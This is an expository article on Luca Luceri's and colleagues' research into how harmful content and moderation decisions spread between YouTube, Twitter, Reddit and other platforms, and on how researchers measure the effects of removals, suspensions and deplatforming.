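# Luca Luceri's research on the cross-platform spread of harmful content and its moderation

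## Why harmful content has to be followed across platforms

Luca Luceri studies how misinformation, manipulation and abuse spread on social media. He is a research assistant professor of computer science at the University of Southern California (USC) and a lead scientist at its Information Sciences Institute. The institute, in its profile *Luca Luceri*, places his work in computational social science, which uses large datasets, machine learning and network analysis to study how people behave. Part of his work addresses the problem that a social media company can delete a video or ban a user only on its own service, while links, copies, users and organised campaigns move between services all the time.

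Luceri earned his doctorate at the University of Bern and came to USC as a postdoctoral fellow in 2022, according to ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian researchers in North America. Emilio Ferrara, also at USC, is a regular co-author. Luceri is often not the lead author. Valerio La Gatta led a study of YouTube videos on Twitter, and Federico Cinus and Marco Minici led a study of coordinated accounts before the 2024 US election.

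### The CARISMA project

Some of this research is part of CARISMA ("CAll for Regulation support In Social MediA"), which the Swiss National Science Foundation is funding from January 2023 to December 2026. Luceri is a co-principal investigator. The University of Zurich's *Current Projects* lists Silvia Giordano, Natascha Just and Filippo Menczer as the grant applicants. Giordano's university in southern Switzerland, SUPSI, leads the project. It named Zurich, Indiana University, USC and a university in St. Pölten, Austria, as partners in *ISIN capofila del progetto CARISMA per regolamentare i social media*.

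Luceri and five colleagues explained the reasoning behind the project in a short article published as it began, *Using Science To Guide Social Media Regulation* (Giordano, Menczer and colleagues, 2023). They argued that policymakers have no way to predict what a given rule will do, such as when slowing down sharing works better than making a suspicious post less visible, or when suspending people backfires. They wanted a "clear, traceable, and replicable" method for answering such questions, so that others could follow and repeat the steps from evidence to recommendation. They planned for media policy specialists to draw up the options and for computational researchers to estimate the effects of each, partly with a simulator of social networks.

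Platforms' content moderation is hard to study because little about it is public. Luceri told Cohen (2023), in *Cracking the Code of Content Moderation*, that companies often change their moderation strategies and do not communicate them clearly. Users cannot look up, for instance, how many violations lead to a temporary or permanent suspension. Researchers therefore have to infer the rules from outcomes they can observe, such as which videos and accounts disappear.

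### Moderation, source platforms and target platforms

Content moderation is what a platform does about content or accounts that break its rules. The platform can label a post as false or disputed, demote it so that fewer people see it, or remove it. It can also suspend the account temporarily or permanently. Giordano and colleagues also mention "friction", a milder measure that makes a post slightly harder to share.

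The source platform is the one that hosts a piece of content, and the target platform is the one where people share it by link or copy. When someone tweets a YouTube video, YouTube is the source and Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) is the target.

The distinction matters because a moderation decision on one platform can have a different effect on the other. If YouTube removes a video, every link to it stops working, although the tweets that carried the link stay up. If YouTube only demotes the video in its recommendations, the links still work. Twitter can suspend every account that shared the video, but the video stays on YouTube. La Gatta, Luceri and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Interconnected Nature of Online Harm and Moderation* whether a target platform could use the source platform's moderation decisions. Luceri told Cohen that knowing one platform has judged something harmful can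 inform what another does about it.

### Four ways in which platforms are connected

The simplest connection between platforms is a link, as when a user tweets the address of a YouTube video alleging election fraud. La Gatta and colleagues studied this kind of sharing in 600 million tweets about the 2020 US election. Links are convenient for research because the address is the same wherever it appears, so a program can match a tweet to a video exactly.

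Re-uploaded copies are hard to follow. The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 streamed the shooting live on Facebook, and users then uploaded copies to YouTube and other sites. Each copy had a new address and no link back to the original, so removing one left the others online. To trace such copies, researchers have to compare the images or the sound, but people who re-upload banned footage often crop or edit it, which makes the copies harder to match.

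Users can also move to another platform after a ban. Twitter banned Donald Trump in January 2021, and his media company launched its own platform, Truth Social, in 2022. When the user is less famous, it is harder to establish that an account on the new platform belongs to the same person as the suspended one, since people don't have to keep the same username.

In the remaining case, one group runs the same campaign on several platforms at once, so nothing needs to travel between them. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), Cinus, Luceri, Minici and Ferrara looked for such campaigns before the 2024 US election and reported Telegram channels and X accounts that promoted the same websites. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence than a shared file or a known identity, since people with the same politics also tend to read and share the same things.

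These connections can combine. For example, Truth Social, which a banned user founded, was among the sites that the coordinated accounts in the 2024 data linked to most often, so its posts were reaching other platforms through links.

### What a study of one platform can get wrong

Using data from one platform to draw conclusions about harmful content in general is a problem. Many other questions need data from only one platform. For instance, Luceri and Francesco Pierri studied how Twitter dealt with new accounts during the invasion of Ukraine and the 2022 French presidential election, and tweets were the right data for that.

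Researchers who study only one platform can miss where its content came from. A dataset of tweets may contain a link to a YouTube video, but not the video itself or any record that YouTube later removed it. An analyst who looks only at the wording of the tweets may therefore classify one reading "everyone should watch this" as harmless. Researchers who study only YouTube can likewise miss where its videos spread. YouTube does not directly support sharing within the platform, and its share button offers Twitter, Reddit, Facebook and other services. For that reason, *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) used data from other platforms to judge a change in YouTube's moderation.

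Another mistake is to count displaced activity as reduced activity. In an invented example, a platform closes a forum whose 1,000 members each post ten hateful comments a day. Daily hateful comments on the platform fall from 10,000 to 2,000, a drop of 80 per cent. But if 500 of the members now post ten a day elsewhere, the total across both platforms is 7,000, and the true drop is 30 per cent. The move might still do some good, because the new platform may have a much smaller audience, but the original platform's data cannot show that either.

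In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) analysed 53 million comments by nearly 34,000 users to measure the effects of a mass ban on Reddit. These comments can show in detail how people behaved on Reddit after the ban, but not whether a user who left Reddit stopped commenting altogether or moved to another platform. When a moderation decision on one platform causes a change on another, the change is called spillover, and measuring it requires data from both platforms.

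Researchers who study one platform at a time can also miss coordination altogether. For example, a Telegram channel and an X account might post the same fifteen obscure web pages in the same month. If neither closely matches anything else on its own platform, a search within either platform will find nothing unusual. The similarity appears only when someone compares the two directly. Cinus and colleagues note that most earlier work on coordinated campaigns was limited to single platforms, predominantly Twitter. One likely reason is that Twitter data was for years the easiest to get.

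### What outside researchers can see

Researchers outside the companies mostly collect data through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request posts or account details in bulk. Each platform decides what its API returns. This usually includes the text of public posts, the links in them and the time of posting, but information about moderation is much scarcer.

In *USC researchers look to clean up social media*, an article in USC's student newspaper, the Daily Trojan, Luceri said of a suspended Twitter account that "we know only whether it was suspended or not". The API gave no suspension date, which is a serious gap for cross-platform work. Suppose a user tweets a video on Monday, YouTube removes the video on Wednesday, and months later a researcher finds that the account no longer exists. Twitter may have acted on Tuesday, before YouTube did, or much later for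 an unrelated reason. A team that checks the account every day can narrow down the date, but only if it began checking before the suspension.

Access to platform data then got worse. Twitter withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts on Facebook. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026), Boutopoulou, lead author of a report on the subject for a British taskforce, describes a growing mismatch since then between the demand for independent evidence and the supply of data. For the 2024 election study, Cinus and colleagues took Facebook posts from CrowdTangle shortly before it closed, gathered X posts through the site's web interface, and used Telegram's API for public chats. Researchers can no longer repeat the Facebook part with the same tool.

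The main source of new access is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest duties fall on platforms that about a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. Google, Meta and X all run such platforms, and Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the European Commission added Reddit to the list of these platforms in August 2026. Under Article 40, researchers apply to the platform itself for data that is already public, and to a national regulator for "vetted researcher" status if they want internal data. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most of the big platforms because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, it tells applicants to consider first whether public data would be enough.

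A vetted researcher must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests and publish the results for free, among other conditions. Researchers outside Europe can qualify, as *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains, but the purpose of their research has to concern risks in the EU. A team in Los Angeles studying an American election would have to show that its research meets this condition.

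The route to internal data has so far produced very little. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and learned the following February that it had failed on five of seven points, its members report in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, judging by a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) wrote up in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Weller also pointed out that a project covering several platforms, as research like Luceri's does, needs a separate application for each.

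Public data is easier to obtain, though access depends on the platform. X has been charging $5,000 a month for the "Pro" tier of its API. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million, of which €40 million was for failures in researcher access. X has since promised to give eligible researchers free access and to drop the contract terms that forbid them to scrape (automatically copy) public pages. The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 16 July, gives X six months, until January 2027, to carry this out. A board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient.

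Meta offers researchers a tool called the Content Library. To test it, Bekavac and Palmieri (*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, 2026) ran dummy accounts on Instagram during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded every post the accounts received, and searched the library for the same posts. Because the library leaves out accounts below a certain number of followers, 49.35 per cent of the posts were missing. The data on the remaining posts lacked most signs of moderation, such as warning labels and flags for demotion.

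The same test on TikTok found that between 17.7 and 23.3 per cent of posts became inaccessible to researchers within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was roughly double for political posts. This gap is especially serious for research on moderation, since the missing posts are often the ones the platform acted on. To avoid it, researchers have to collect posts before the platform removes them, which means collecting a great deal of ordinary material as well.

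As a Google service, YouTube comes under the same EU rules. Its API has also had gaps, and the Daily Trojan reported that Luceri's team could not extend its research because it lacked information from YouTube and X.

Telegram's API let Cinus and colleagues download messages, attachments and channel details from public chats, which in some respects is more than Meta's library offers. But Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* did not list Telegram among the companies covered in July 2025, and Peers does not mention it among the additions of August 2026. If the DSA's access duties do not apply to Telegram, researchers depend on the company's goodwill, as they did with Twitter until 2023.

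## How removed YouTube videos were traced on Twitter

Anyone can check whether a YouTube video is still online without access to YouTube's internal records. Valerio La Gatta, Luca Luceri, Francesco Fabbri and Emilio Ferrara used this to study YouTube's moderation with data from Twitter.

The researchers extracted the YouTube links from their 600 million tweets about the 2020 election and checked which of the videos YouTube's moderators had since removed. They then compared how the removed videos and those left up had spread on Twitter, and who had shared them. Because they used YouTube's later decisions to label the videos, they did not have to judge the videos themselves.

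La Gatta and colleagues found that Twitter users shared moderated videos extensively. Luceri told Cohen that these videos also spread faster, with many more tweets linking to them in their first week on Twitter. The people who shared them tended to retweet other users' posts, while those who shared the remaining videos wrote more tweets of their own.

Users who shared moderated videos were on the far right, backed Donald Trump and endorsed conspiracy theories, while the other users were less extreme and more politically varied. Twitter eventually suspended a fraction of the first group, but they were not necessarily bots and did not appear to be involved in state-backed information operations. A platform that looked only for bots or foreign agents would therefore have missed many of them.

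Cohen's article also credits the team with proving that harmful content from YouTube "significantly pollutes" discussion on Twitter. That claim goes further than the findings above, which show that one group of Twitter users spread these videos quickly. The effect on other users depends on who saw the tweets.

### Popularity and the chance of removal

Moderated videos spread faster, possibly because people are more eager to share videos that break the rules, or because YouTube is more likely to notice a video once many people have shared it.

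The second reason could produce the result by itself. Suppose people tweet 10,000 videos, 1,000 of which break the rules, and a tenth of both the rule-breaking and the compliant videos go viral, so breaking the rules doesn't affect popularity. If YouTube catches half of the viral rule-breaking videos but only a tenth of the obscure ones, it removes 50 viral videos and 90 obscure ones. About 36 per cent of the removed videos are then viral, compared with under 10 per cent of those left up.

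In *The COVID-19 Infodemic*, Yang, Pierri and colleagues (2020) compared links posted on Twitter and Facebook during the pandemic. The more popular a YouTube video was on either platform, the more likely it was to be unavailable later, and the trend was stronger on Twitter. They suggested that viral videos attract more abuse reports. But the same pattern would appear if misinformation were more popular than other content, so it doesn't confirm their explanation. Comparing removed videos with similar ones that YouTube missed would help distinguish the two possibilities.

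A study that starts from tweets mostly finds videos that YouTube was slow to remove. According to *Covid-Related Misinformation on YouTube* (Knuutila, Herasimenka and colleagues, 2020), YouTube removed over six million videos in the first three months of 2020 and reported that 75 per cent of them had fewer than ten views when they were removed. Few of those little-watched videos can have reached Twitter.

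The political difference between the two groups of users is less vulnerable to these problems, but it may partly reflect the topic. If many of the removed videos alleged that Trump had been cheated, it is not surprising that his supporters shared them.

### Is removal a good label for harm?

A video can disappear because moderators removed it, its owner deleted it or made it private, or YouTube closed the whole channel, perhaps over copyright, so only some disappearances suggest that the video was harmful.

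Yang and colleagues defined suspicious videos broadly, as any that had been removed or made private. Of 16,669 videos shared on both Twitter and Facebook, 1,828 (11 per cent) met this definition. To check it, the team searched the web for the titles of about 3 per cent of the missing videos and looked for copies on BitChute, a video site with little moderation. They identified what 40 deleted videos had been about, and 90 per cent of these contained misinformation.

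The true share of videos containing misinformation is probably lower. People are more likely to re-upload banned conspiracy videos to BitChute than deleted videos on topics such as cooking, so the videos the team could identify were also more likely to contain misinformation. Three per cent of 1,828 is about 55 videos, and if none of the 15 or so unidentified ones contained misinformation, the share would fall to about 65 per cent.

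Knuutila and colleagues used a narrower definition. They followed links to 1,091,876 videos about COVID-19 and recorded the reason YouTube displayed for each missing one. YouTube had removed 8,105 of the videos, less than 1 per cent, for breaking its Community Guidelines. Their sample was different, but the gap between 11 per cent and less than 1 per cent suggests that many videos go missing for other reasons. The team assumed, without watching the videos, that YouTube had removed most of the 8,105 for false or misleading claims, though the guidelines also forbid nudity and harassment.

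A better test is to label videos while they are still online and then track which ones disappear. KInIT, a Slovak research institute, did this with weekly checks over three years. Its paper *Does YouTube fight misinformation videos?* reports that 21.1 per cent of the videos promoting misinformation disappeared, compared with 6.3 per cent of neutral videos and 6.4 per cent of those debunking misinformation. Videos promoting misinformation were therefore over three times as likely to disappear as the others, but most stayed online.

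The share of removed videos that promoted misinformation depends heavily on which missing videos count as removed. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 videos promoted misinformation and 900 were neutral, about 21 of the 100 and 57 of the 900 would disappear, so only 27 per cent of the missing videos would have promoted misinformation. KInIT found that YouTube cited a breach of its guidelines for 21.5 per cent of the missing misinformation videos and 0.5 per cent of the missing neutral ones. Counting only those videos raises the share of misinformation to about 94 per cent, but finds fewer than five of the original 100 misinformation videos.

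The label in the election study is closer to the narrow definition, because La Gatta and colleagues looked for videos that YouTube's moderators had removed, so most of their moderated videos probably did break a rule. The videos that YouTube left up are the weaker part of the comparison, because they must have included a good deal of misinformation too.

One reason is that YouTube changed its rules partway through. It announced only on 8 December 2020 that it would remove videos alleging that widespread fraud had changed the election result, according to The Japan Times' *YouTube moves against election misinformation* (2021). Such videos had made up about a third of all election-related video shares on Twitter in November, when they did not yet break that rule.

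### What happened to people who shared videos about election fraud

In *Characterizing YouTube and BitChute Content and Mobilizers During U.S. Election Fraud Discussions* (2022), Childs, Trujillo and colleagues studied the same election without using removal as a label. They examined everyone who had linked to YouTube or BitChute in an existing collection of tweets about election fraud, posted between 23 October and 16 December 2020. About 92 per cent of the users they could classify belonged to communities that promoted the fraud claims. Yet 12,003 of the 13,611 YouTube videos in the collection were still available on 1 January 2021.

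A detection tool classified only 2.8 per cent of the accounts as automated. The team used verified status as a rough measure of political elites, and 0.26 per cent of the accounts were verified. Most of the sharers appeared to be ordinary users, which fits what La Gatta and colleagues found.

People promoting the fraud claims linked to YouTube about 28 times as often as to BitChute, and their tweets linking to YouTube got 14.1 retweets on average, against 7.6 for those linking to BitChute. But the users who linked to BitChute were more likely to lose their accounts when Twitter suspended promoters of election conspiracy theories in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol.

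| Links the account shared | Accounts | Suspended in January 2021 | Not suspended then |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube only | 35,665 | 4,246 (11.9%) | 31,419 (88.1%) |
| BitChute only | 881 | 165 (18.7%) | 716 (81.3%) |
| Both | 539 | 141 (26.2%) | 398 (73.8%) |

Twitter later suspended 306 of the 1,420 accounts that had linked to BitChute. If it had flagged every account with a BitChute link, nearly four in five of the flags would have been false alarms, judged by its own suspensions. It would also have missed 4,246 of the 4,552 suspended accounts, or 93 per cent, which had linked only to YouTube. Flagging every YouTube link would have caught those accounts, along with more than 31,000 that Twitter did not suspend.

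Some of the apparent false alarms may have been early warnings. When Childs and colleagues later checked the 1,420 BitChute sharers, only 689 were still active. Twitter may have suspended some of the others after January, and some may have left by choice.

Suspension is not a neutral measure of harm either. The New Statesman found that Twitter's purge fell mostly on a group linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory and largely overlooked the more mainstream promoters of the fraud claims, who included nearly all the elected politicians. *Examining Factors Associated with Twitter Account Suspension* (2021) reports that suspended users in the wider election discussion also leaned right. Users who shared moderated videos leaned right too, so a link between sharing and suspension could partly reflect what both groups were talking about.

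These rates apply to people who shared any YouTube video about election fraud. A link to a video that YouTube removed might be a better warning sign, but that would need to be tested separately.

### The same approach with vaccine videos

Researchers can also use removed videos to find people whose other posts are worth examining. In *YouTube COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*, Axelrod, Harper and Paolillo (2022) searched 2021 tweets about vaccines for users who had linked to at least one unavailable video, then studied the videos those users had shared that were still online. This gave them 339,763 tweets and 34,819 videos.

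Three coders watched 5,201 of the most shared videos. They marked 2,234 (43 per cent) as containing negative messages about vaccination and 1,806 (35 per cent) as containing positive ones; some contained both. The researchers concluded that these users kept sharing anti-vaccine material despite the removals. They also noticed that users often linked to pro-vaccine videos to argue against them, so the video alone was not enough to tell what the tweet meant.

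Without a comparison group, the study cannot show how these users differed from people who had never shared a removed video. One fitness channel's Twitter account posted 30,417 of the tweets, about 9 per cent of the total, apparently to promote itself. The sample also included some pro-vaccine videos because an Indian state broadcaster had deleted its own livestreams. YouTube's API did not give the reason for a deletion, so the team could not filter out such cases automatically.

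Axelrod and colleagues blamed differences between the two platforms' policies for the "leakage" of such material between them, and called for closer cooperation.

### Should platforms share their removals?

If platforms adopted La Gatta and colleagues' idea of reusing each other's decisions, YouTube might send Twitter the address of each video it removes, along with the rule the video broke. Twitter could then find the tweets that link to the video.

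Timing is a serious problem for this idea. Moderated videos spread fastest on Twitter in their first week, but YouTube took an average of 41 days to remove COVID-19 misinformation, based on the 420 videos for which Knuutila and colleagues could estimate the delay. If election videos took a similar time to remove, the notice would arrive after most people had seen the tweet, when the link no longer worked.

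Even a late notice from YouTube could help Twitter look for other versions of a removed video if it included a digital fingerprint. Knuutila and colleagues found 89 uploads of *Plandemic*, a film claiming that the coronavirus was made in a laboratory to profit from vaccines. Childs and colleagues suggested that Twitter could in turn alert YouTube when it detected a new disinformation campaign, since Twitter sees sooner what is spreading.

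Platforms already share fingerprints of child sexual abuse images and terrorist material. *The Rise of Content Cartels*, by the legal scholar Douek (2020), uses "content cartels" to mean arrangements in which platforms work together to remove material or people without adequate oversight. One of Douek's main concerns is that mistakes spread. If one company wrongly adds an image to the shared terrorism database, all the others become more likely to remove it. In 2008 a British watchdog mistakenly put a Scorpions album cover on its list of child abuse images. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users could not edit Wikipedia at all.

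Douek also argues that joint decisions are harder to challenge. Nobody outside the terrorism database's membership knows what is in it or who added each item, so a user whose post disappears may not know which company to appeal to. A central list would also give governments a single place to apply pressure. These problems are worse for political misinformation than for child abuse images, because people disagree far more about what counts as misinformation. TechFreedom's *The First Amendment's Boundary Between Expression and Commerce* introduces a collection of essays on a related legal question, how antitrust law should treat moderation decisions, including joint ones.

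Douek does not reject cooperation, however, provided that someone independent can oversee systems such as the shared database. The owner of JustPaste.it, who ran the small site alone from Poland, could not moderate the Islamic State propaganda that people posted there in Arabic. Joining the database gave the owner a less drastic option than removing all Arabic content.

Twitter could address these objections by having a person review the tweet under Twitter's own rules after a notice from YouTube, instead of removing it automatically. This would protect someone who had shared the video to criticise it. The suspension figures support this approach, since a link alone poorly predicted which accounts Twitter would suspend.

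But review only works if the reviewer can decide independently. Once YouTube has deleted a video, a reviewer at Twitter can't watch it unless YouTube supplies a copy. Without one, the reviewer can only read the tweet and trust YouTube's judgement, so YouTube's errors would still spread to Twitter, only more slowly. YouTube would also have to tell Twitter when it reversed a decision.

### YouTube's rule changes since 2023

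YouTube has since dropped some of the rules behind these removals. In 2023 it stopped removing false claims that fraud had changed the result of past US presidential elections, and in 2024 it ended its separate COVID-19 rules, as CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reports. COVID-19 misinformation is now covered by a broader medical policy.

The same video alleging widespread fraud in 2020 could therefore count as moderated in a study of 2021 removals and as acceptable in a study done today. This makes the label particularly unreliable for comparing elections, because a fall in removals after 2023 could mean only that YouTube had stopped looking for such videos.

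In September 2025 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told a congressional committee that creators whose channels it had closed for repeatedly breaking the old election and COVID-19 rules could return. They have to apply, and YouTube planned to begin with a small portion of them, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube will reinstate accounts banned for Biden-era misinformation violations*. This could affect many videos, as account closures accounted for 35 per cent of the missing misinformation videos in KInIT's sample. If the old videos come back with the channels, links in old tweets may start working again. Researchers repeating an earlier study would then need a record of when each video disappeared and why.

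The changes are also relevant to Douek's warning about government pressure. Alphabet's lawyers told the committee that Biden administration officials had pressed the company to remove pandemic videos that did not break its rules. Republicans in Congress had also pressed technology companies, in their case to undo their moderation policies. If Twitter was acting on YouTube's removals, pressure on YouTube could also have changed what people could post on Twitter.

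## How to tell whether moderation worked

A platform can count the accounts it suspends and the posts it removes, but those counts do not show whether people saw harmful content less often afterwards. To judge that, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if the platform had done nothing. They also have to check other platforms, because the content or the people who posted it may have moved.

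### Whom Twitter suspended in 2022

Researchers can describe which users a platform suspends with data from that platform alone. In *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022) collected 270 million tweets by more than 16 million users around Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the French presidential election two months later. On 23 May 2022 they checked which of the accounts Twitter had suspended, whereas earlier researchers had sometimes waited years to check.

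People opened unusually many accounts around the day of the invasion and around both rounds of the French vote. In the French data, accounts that Twitter later suspended appeared in two waves, each a few days before a round. The team thought these accounts might have been created to influence the discussion. Suspensions also peaked around the two rounds.

| | Ukraine tweets | French election tweets |
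|---|---|---|
| Accounts opened during data collection | 863,017 | 80,623 |
| Share of these suspended by 23 May | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| Share of older accounts suspended by 23 May | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Twitter suspended new accounts at more than ten times the rate of older ones. It may have watched new accounts more closely, as the team suggested, or spammers may have opened a large share of the new ones.

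The suspensions also look very fast, with the median suspended new account lasting one day. But Twitter did not provide suspension dates, so the team estimated them from the last tweet in their data by or to each account. An account that tweeted once about Ukraine on its first day and then advertised cryptocurrency for three weeks would count as suspended on day one, so the true delays were probably longer.

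Suspended accounts replied to other users more than active accounts did and retweeted less. They also tweeted more often, with a median gap between tweets of 6.4 hours in the Ukraine data, compared with 7.9 for active accounts, and 4.1 hours in the French data, compared with 6.5. Two annotators labelled 800 tweets without knowing which accounts Twitter had suspended. They found more spam and more abusive or hateful language in the suspended accounts' tweets, with especially large amounts of spam from suspended accounts that were new.

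Pierri and colleagues also reported that suspended accounts interacted mostly with legitimate users rather than other suspicious accounts, and made excessive use of replies and mentions. Older, active accounts made up at least 93 per cent of the users in each dataset, so almost any account would interact mostly with them.

These findings describe the accounts Twitter suspended, but they can't show whether harm fell. Suppose Twitter suspends 1,000 of 2,000 spammers in March and 2,000 of 10,000 in April. Suspensions have doubled, but the share of spammers caught has fallen from half to a fifth. Pierri and colleagues could not count the rule-breakers Twitter missed, and they acknowledged that many active accounts might have behaved just as badly. They also could not be sure why Twitter suspended an account, because their data typically included less than half of the account's tweets.

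### How much hateful content stays online

To find out what a platform misses, researchers have to identify rule-breaking posts themselves and then check which ones disappear. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They drew samples from all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022, and native speakers labelled 540,000 of them using Twitter's definition of hate speech.

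Five months later, 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter may not have removed all of the other 20 per cent, because users also delete their own tweets. Hateful tweets were only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than non-hateful ones, depending on what else the team took into account. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Twitter was no more likely to remove violent hate speech than other hate speech, and it had suspended only 8.4 per cent of the users who posted hateful tweets.

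The team collected the tweets ten minutes after posting, so they missed anything Twitter blocked sooner. Elon Musk took over Twitter during the five months, so the results mix moderation under two owners. Removals were already low before the takeover, as an earlier estimate for English tweets from 2020 put them at 3.6 per cent after one month.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked whether Twitter could have done better. The software they tested often confused hateful tweets with merely offensive ones, but about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 per cent it scored as most likely to be hateful, so human reviewers could start with those. They estimated that employing enough reviewers to prevent 80 per cent of engagement with hateful English tweets would cost about 1.3 per cent of Twitter's annual revenue.

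### Measuring an effect on other platforms

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would stop recommending videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. The videos stayed online, so people could still share them elsewhere. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Cody Buntain and three co-authors studied whether people did, using 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit submissions from the four months on either side of the announcement.

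Buntain and colleagues used an interrupted time series. In this method, researchers measure the trend before a change, extend it forward, and compare it with what happened. If people had been sharing a group of videos 100 times a day for months, the method would predict 100 shares a day afterwards. A sudden fall to 80 would be a change in level, while a steady decline of one share per day would be a change in trend. They expected a change in trend because YouTube was introducing its new policy gradually.

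YouTube did not publish a list of the affected videos, so the team had to guess which. They used 6,752 videos that a program had classified as conspiracy content, about 86,000 videos from 80 channels that specialised in such content, and about 41,000 from politically extreme channels. They also tracked videos from mainstream news channels for comparison.

After the announcement, sharing of the conspiracy-labelled videos fell by an average of about 0.7 per cent a day on both Twitter and Reddit. Sharing of videos from the extreme channels fell by about 0.3 per cent a day. Mainstream news videos became more popular on both platforms, so people were not simply losing interest in YouTube.

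But sharing of videos from the conspiracy channels rose by about 16 per cent on Reddit and did not change significantly on Twitter. Buntain and colleagues suggested that these channels might have adapted their videos to YouTube's new policy. Alternatively, YouTube might have replaced the videos it no longer recommended with milder ones from the same channels.

The way the team chose the conspiracy-labelled videos may also have exaggerated the fall. The list came from videos that YouTube had recommended between October 2018 and February 2020, so once YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos, fewer new ones could be added. Sharing of the listed videos could then fall even if people had switched to newer conspiracy videos. The sample from the extreme channels did not depend on recommendations in this way, so the smaller fall there is better evidence that YouTube's change had an effect.

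Other events can also interrupt a time series. A week after the announcement, YouTube withdrew a feature that automatically tweeted about users' YouTube activity, and the proportion of tweets with YouTube links dropped sharply. The team accounted for this by including the total number of YouTube links in their model. They could not rule out that Twitter and Reddit had taken their own measures against the same videos, or that audiences had lost interest. They also counted only shares of the videos, not views.

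### Did YouTube's election-fraud ban affect Twitter?

Researchers at New York University, where Buntain's co-authors work, found a similar pattern after YouTube banned election-fraud videos in December 2020. Such videos fell from about a third of election-related video shares on Twitter in November to less than 20 per cent by 21 December, according to The New York Times' *YouTube’s stronger election misinformation policies had a spillover effect on Twitter and Facebook*. By the inauguration on 20 January, the figure was about 5 per cent, according to Wenn's *How Meta, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube plan to address 2024 election misinformation* (2023).

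The ban is a plausible cause, since people can no longer share a removed video. But in Tubefilter's *YouTube’s Election Conspiracies Ban Slashed Spread Of Misinformation On Twitter And Facebook* (2021), Megan Brown, who worked on the study, says interest in the fraud claims may have been fading anyway as Joe Biden's victory became more certain. The Electoral College confirmed his victory on 14 December, in the middle of the first drop. Before the inauguration, Twitter also suspended Trump and tens of thousands of other accounts, which probably contributed to the second drop.

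Comparing links to YouTube videos that claimed fraud with links to articles making the same claims would help show whether the ban reduced sharing. If both declined at the same rate, fading interest would be the better explanation. YouTube's decision in 2023 to allow such videos again offers another test, because sharing should have risen afterwards if the ban had reduced it.

### When banned users and messages move elsewhere

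The NYU finding suggests helpful spillover, but moderation can also push content or users to another platform. Evidence on Twitter's suspensions after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 shows why these effects are hard to weigh against each other.

Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts in the days after the January 6th attack. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) describes a study in *Nature* that used data on more than 500,000 Twitter users. The percentage of tweets linking to misinformation fell sharply. Followers of the suspended accounts had less misinformation to reshare, and some people who regularly spread false claims left Twitter without being suspended. The researchers could not reliably estimate the size of the suspensions' effect, because the attack and its news coverage also changed what people posted.

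Some of the activity may have moved to other accounts on Twitter. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that right-wing influencers and commentators later accounted for a larger share of content, and that their tweets spread more widely, by 12 per cent for the influencers and 88 per cent for the commentators. Their share could have risen simply because another group disappeared, but that alone does not explain the wider spread.

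Activity could also have moved off Twitter, which the Nature study did not measure. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) could follow people between platforms, including those who never posted, because they had data from paid volunteers who let the Nielsen Company track their browsing. Parler was a small social network popular with the far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, and it came back on 25 February with a different host.

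The team compared 344 people who had used Parler in December with 652 similar people who had used other fringe platforms, such as Gab and Rumble. They measured how much each group's activity changed after the shutdown and treated the difference between the two changes as the shutdown's effect on Parler users. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of events that affect both groups equally, such as the news about the Capitol.

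On computers, Parler's shutdown reduced the chance that a user visited the platform on a given day by 7.4 percentage points, but raised the chance of visiting another fringe platform by 10.9 points. On phones, the figures were 17.6 and 15.9 points. Parler users' overall activity on fringe platforms did not change significantly. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues caution that banning individual users may have different effects from shutting down a whole platform. A group whose whole network disappears has a stronger reason to move together.

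Evidence on smaller bans is more encouraging. When Reddit closed two communities, one devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory and one to mocking fat people, some members moved to a similar site called Voat. They generally posted less there than they had on Reddit, according to *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reports that well-known individuals received less attention online after being banned. However, their followers can keep reading similar material from someone else.

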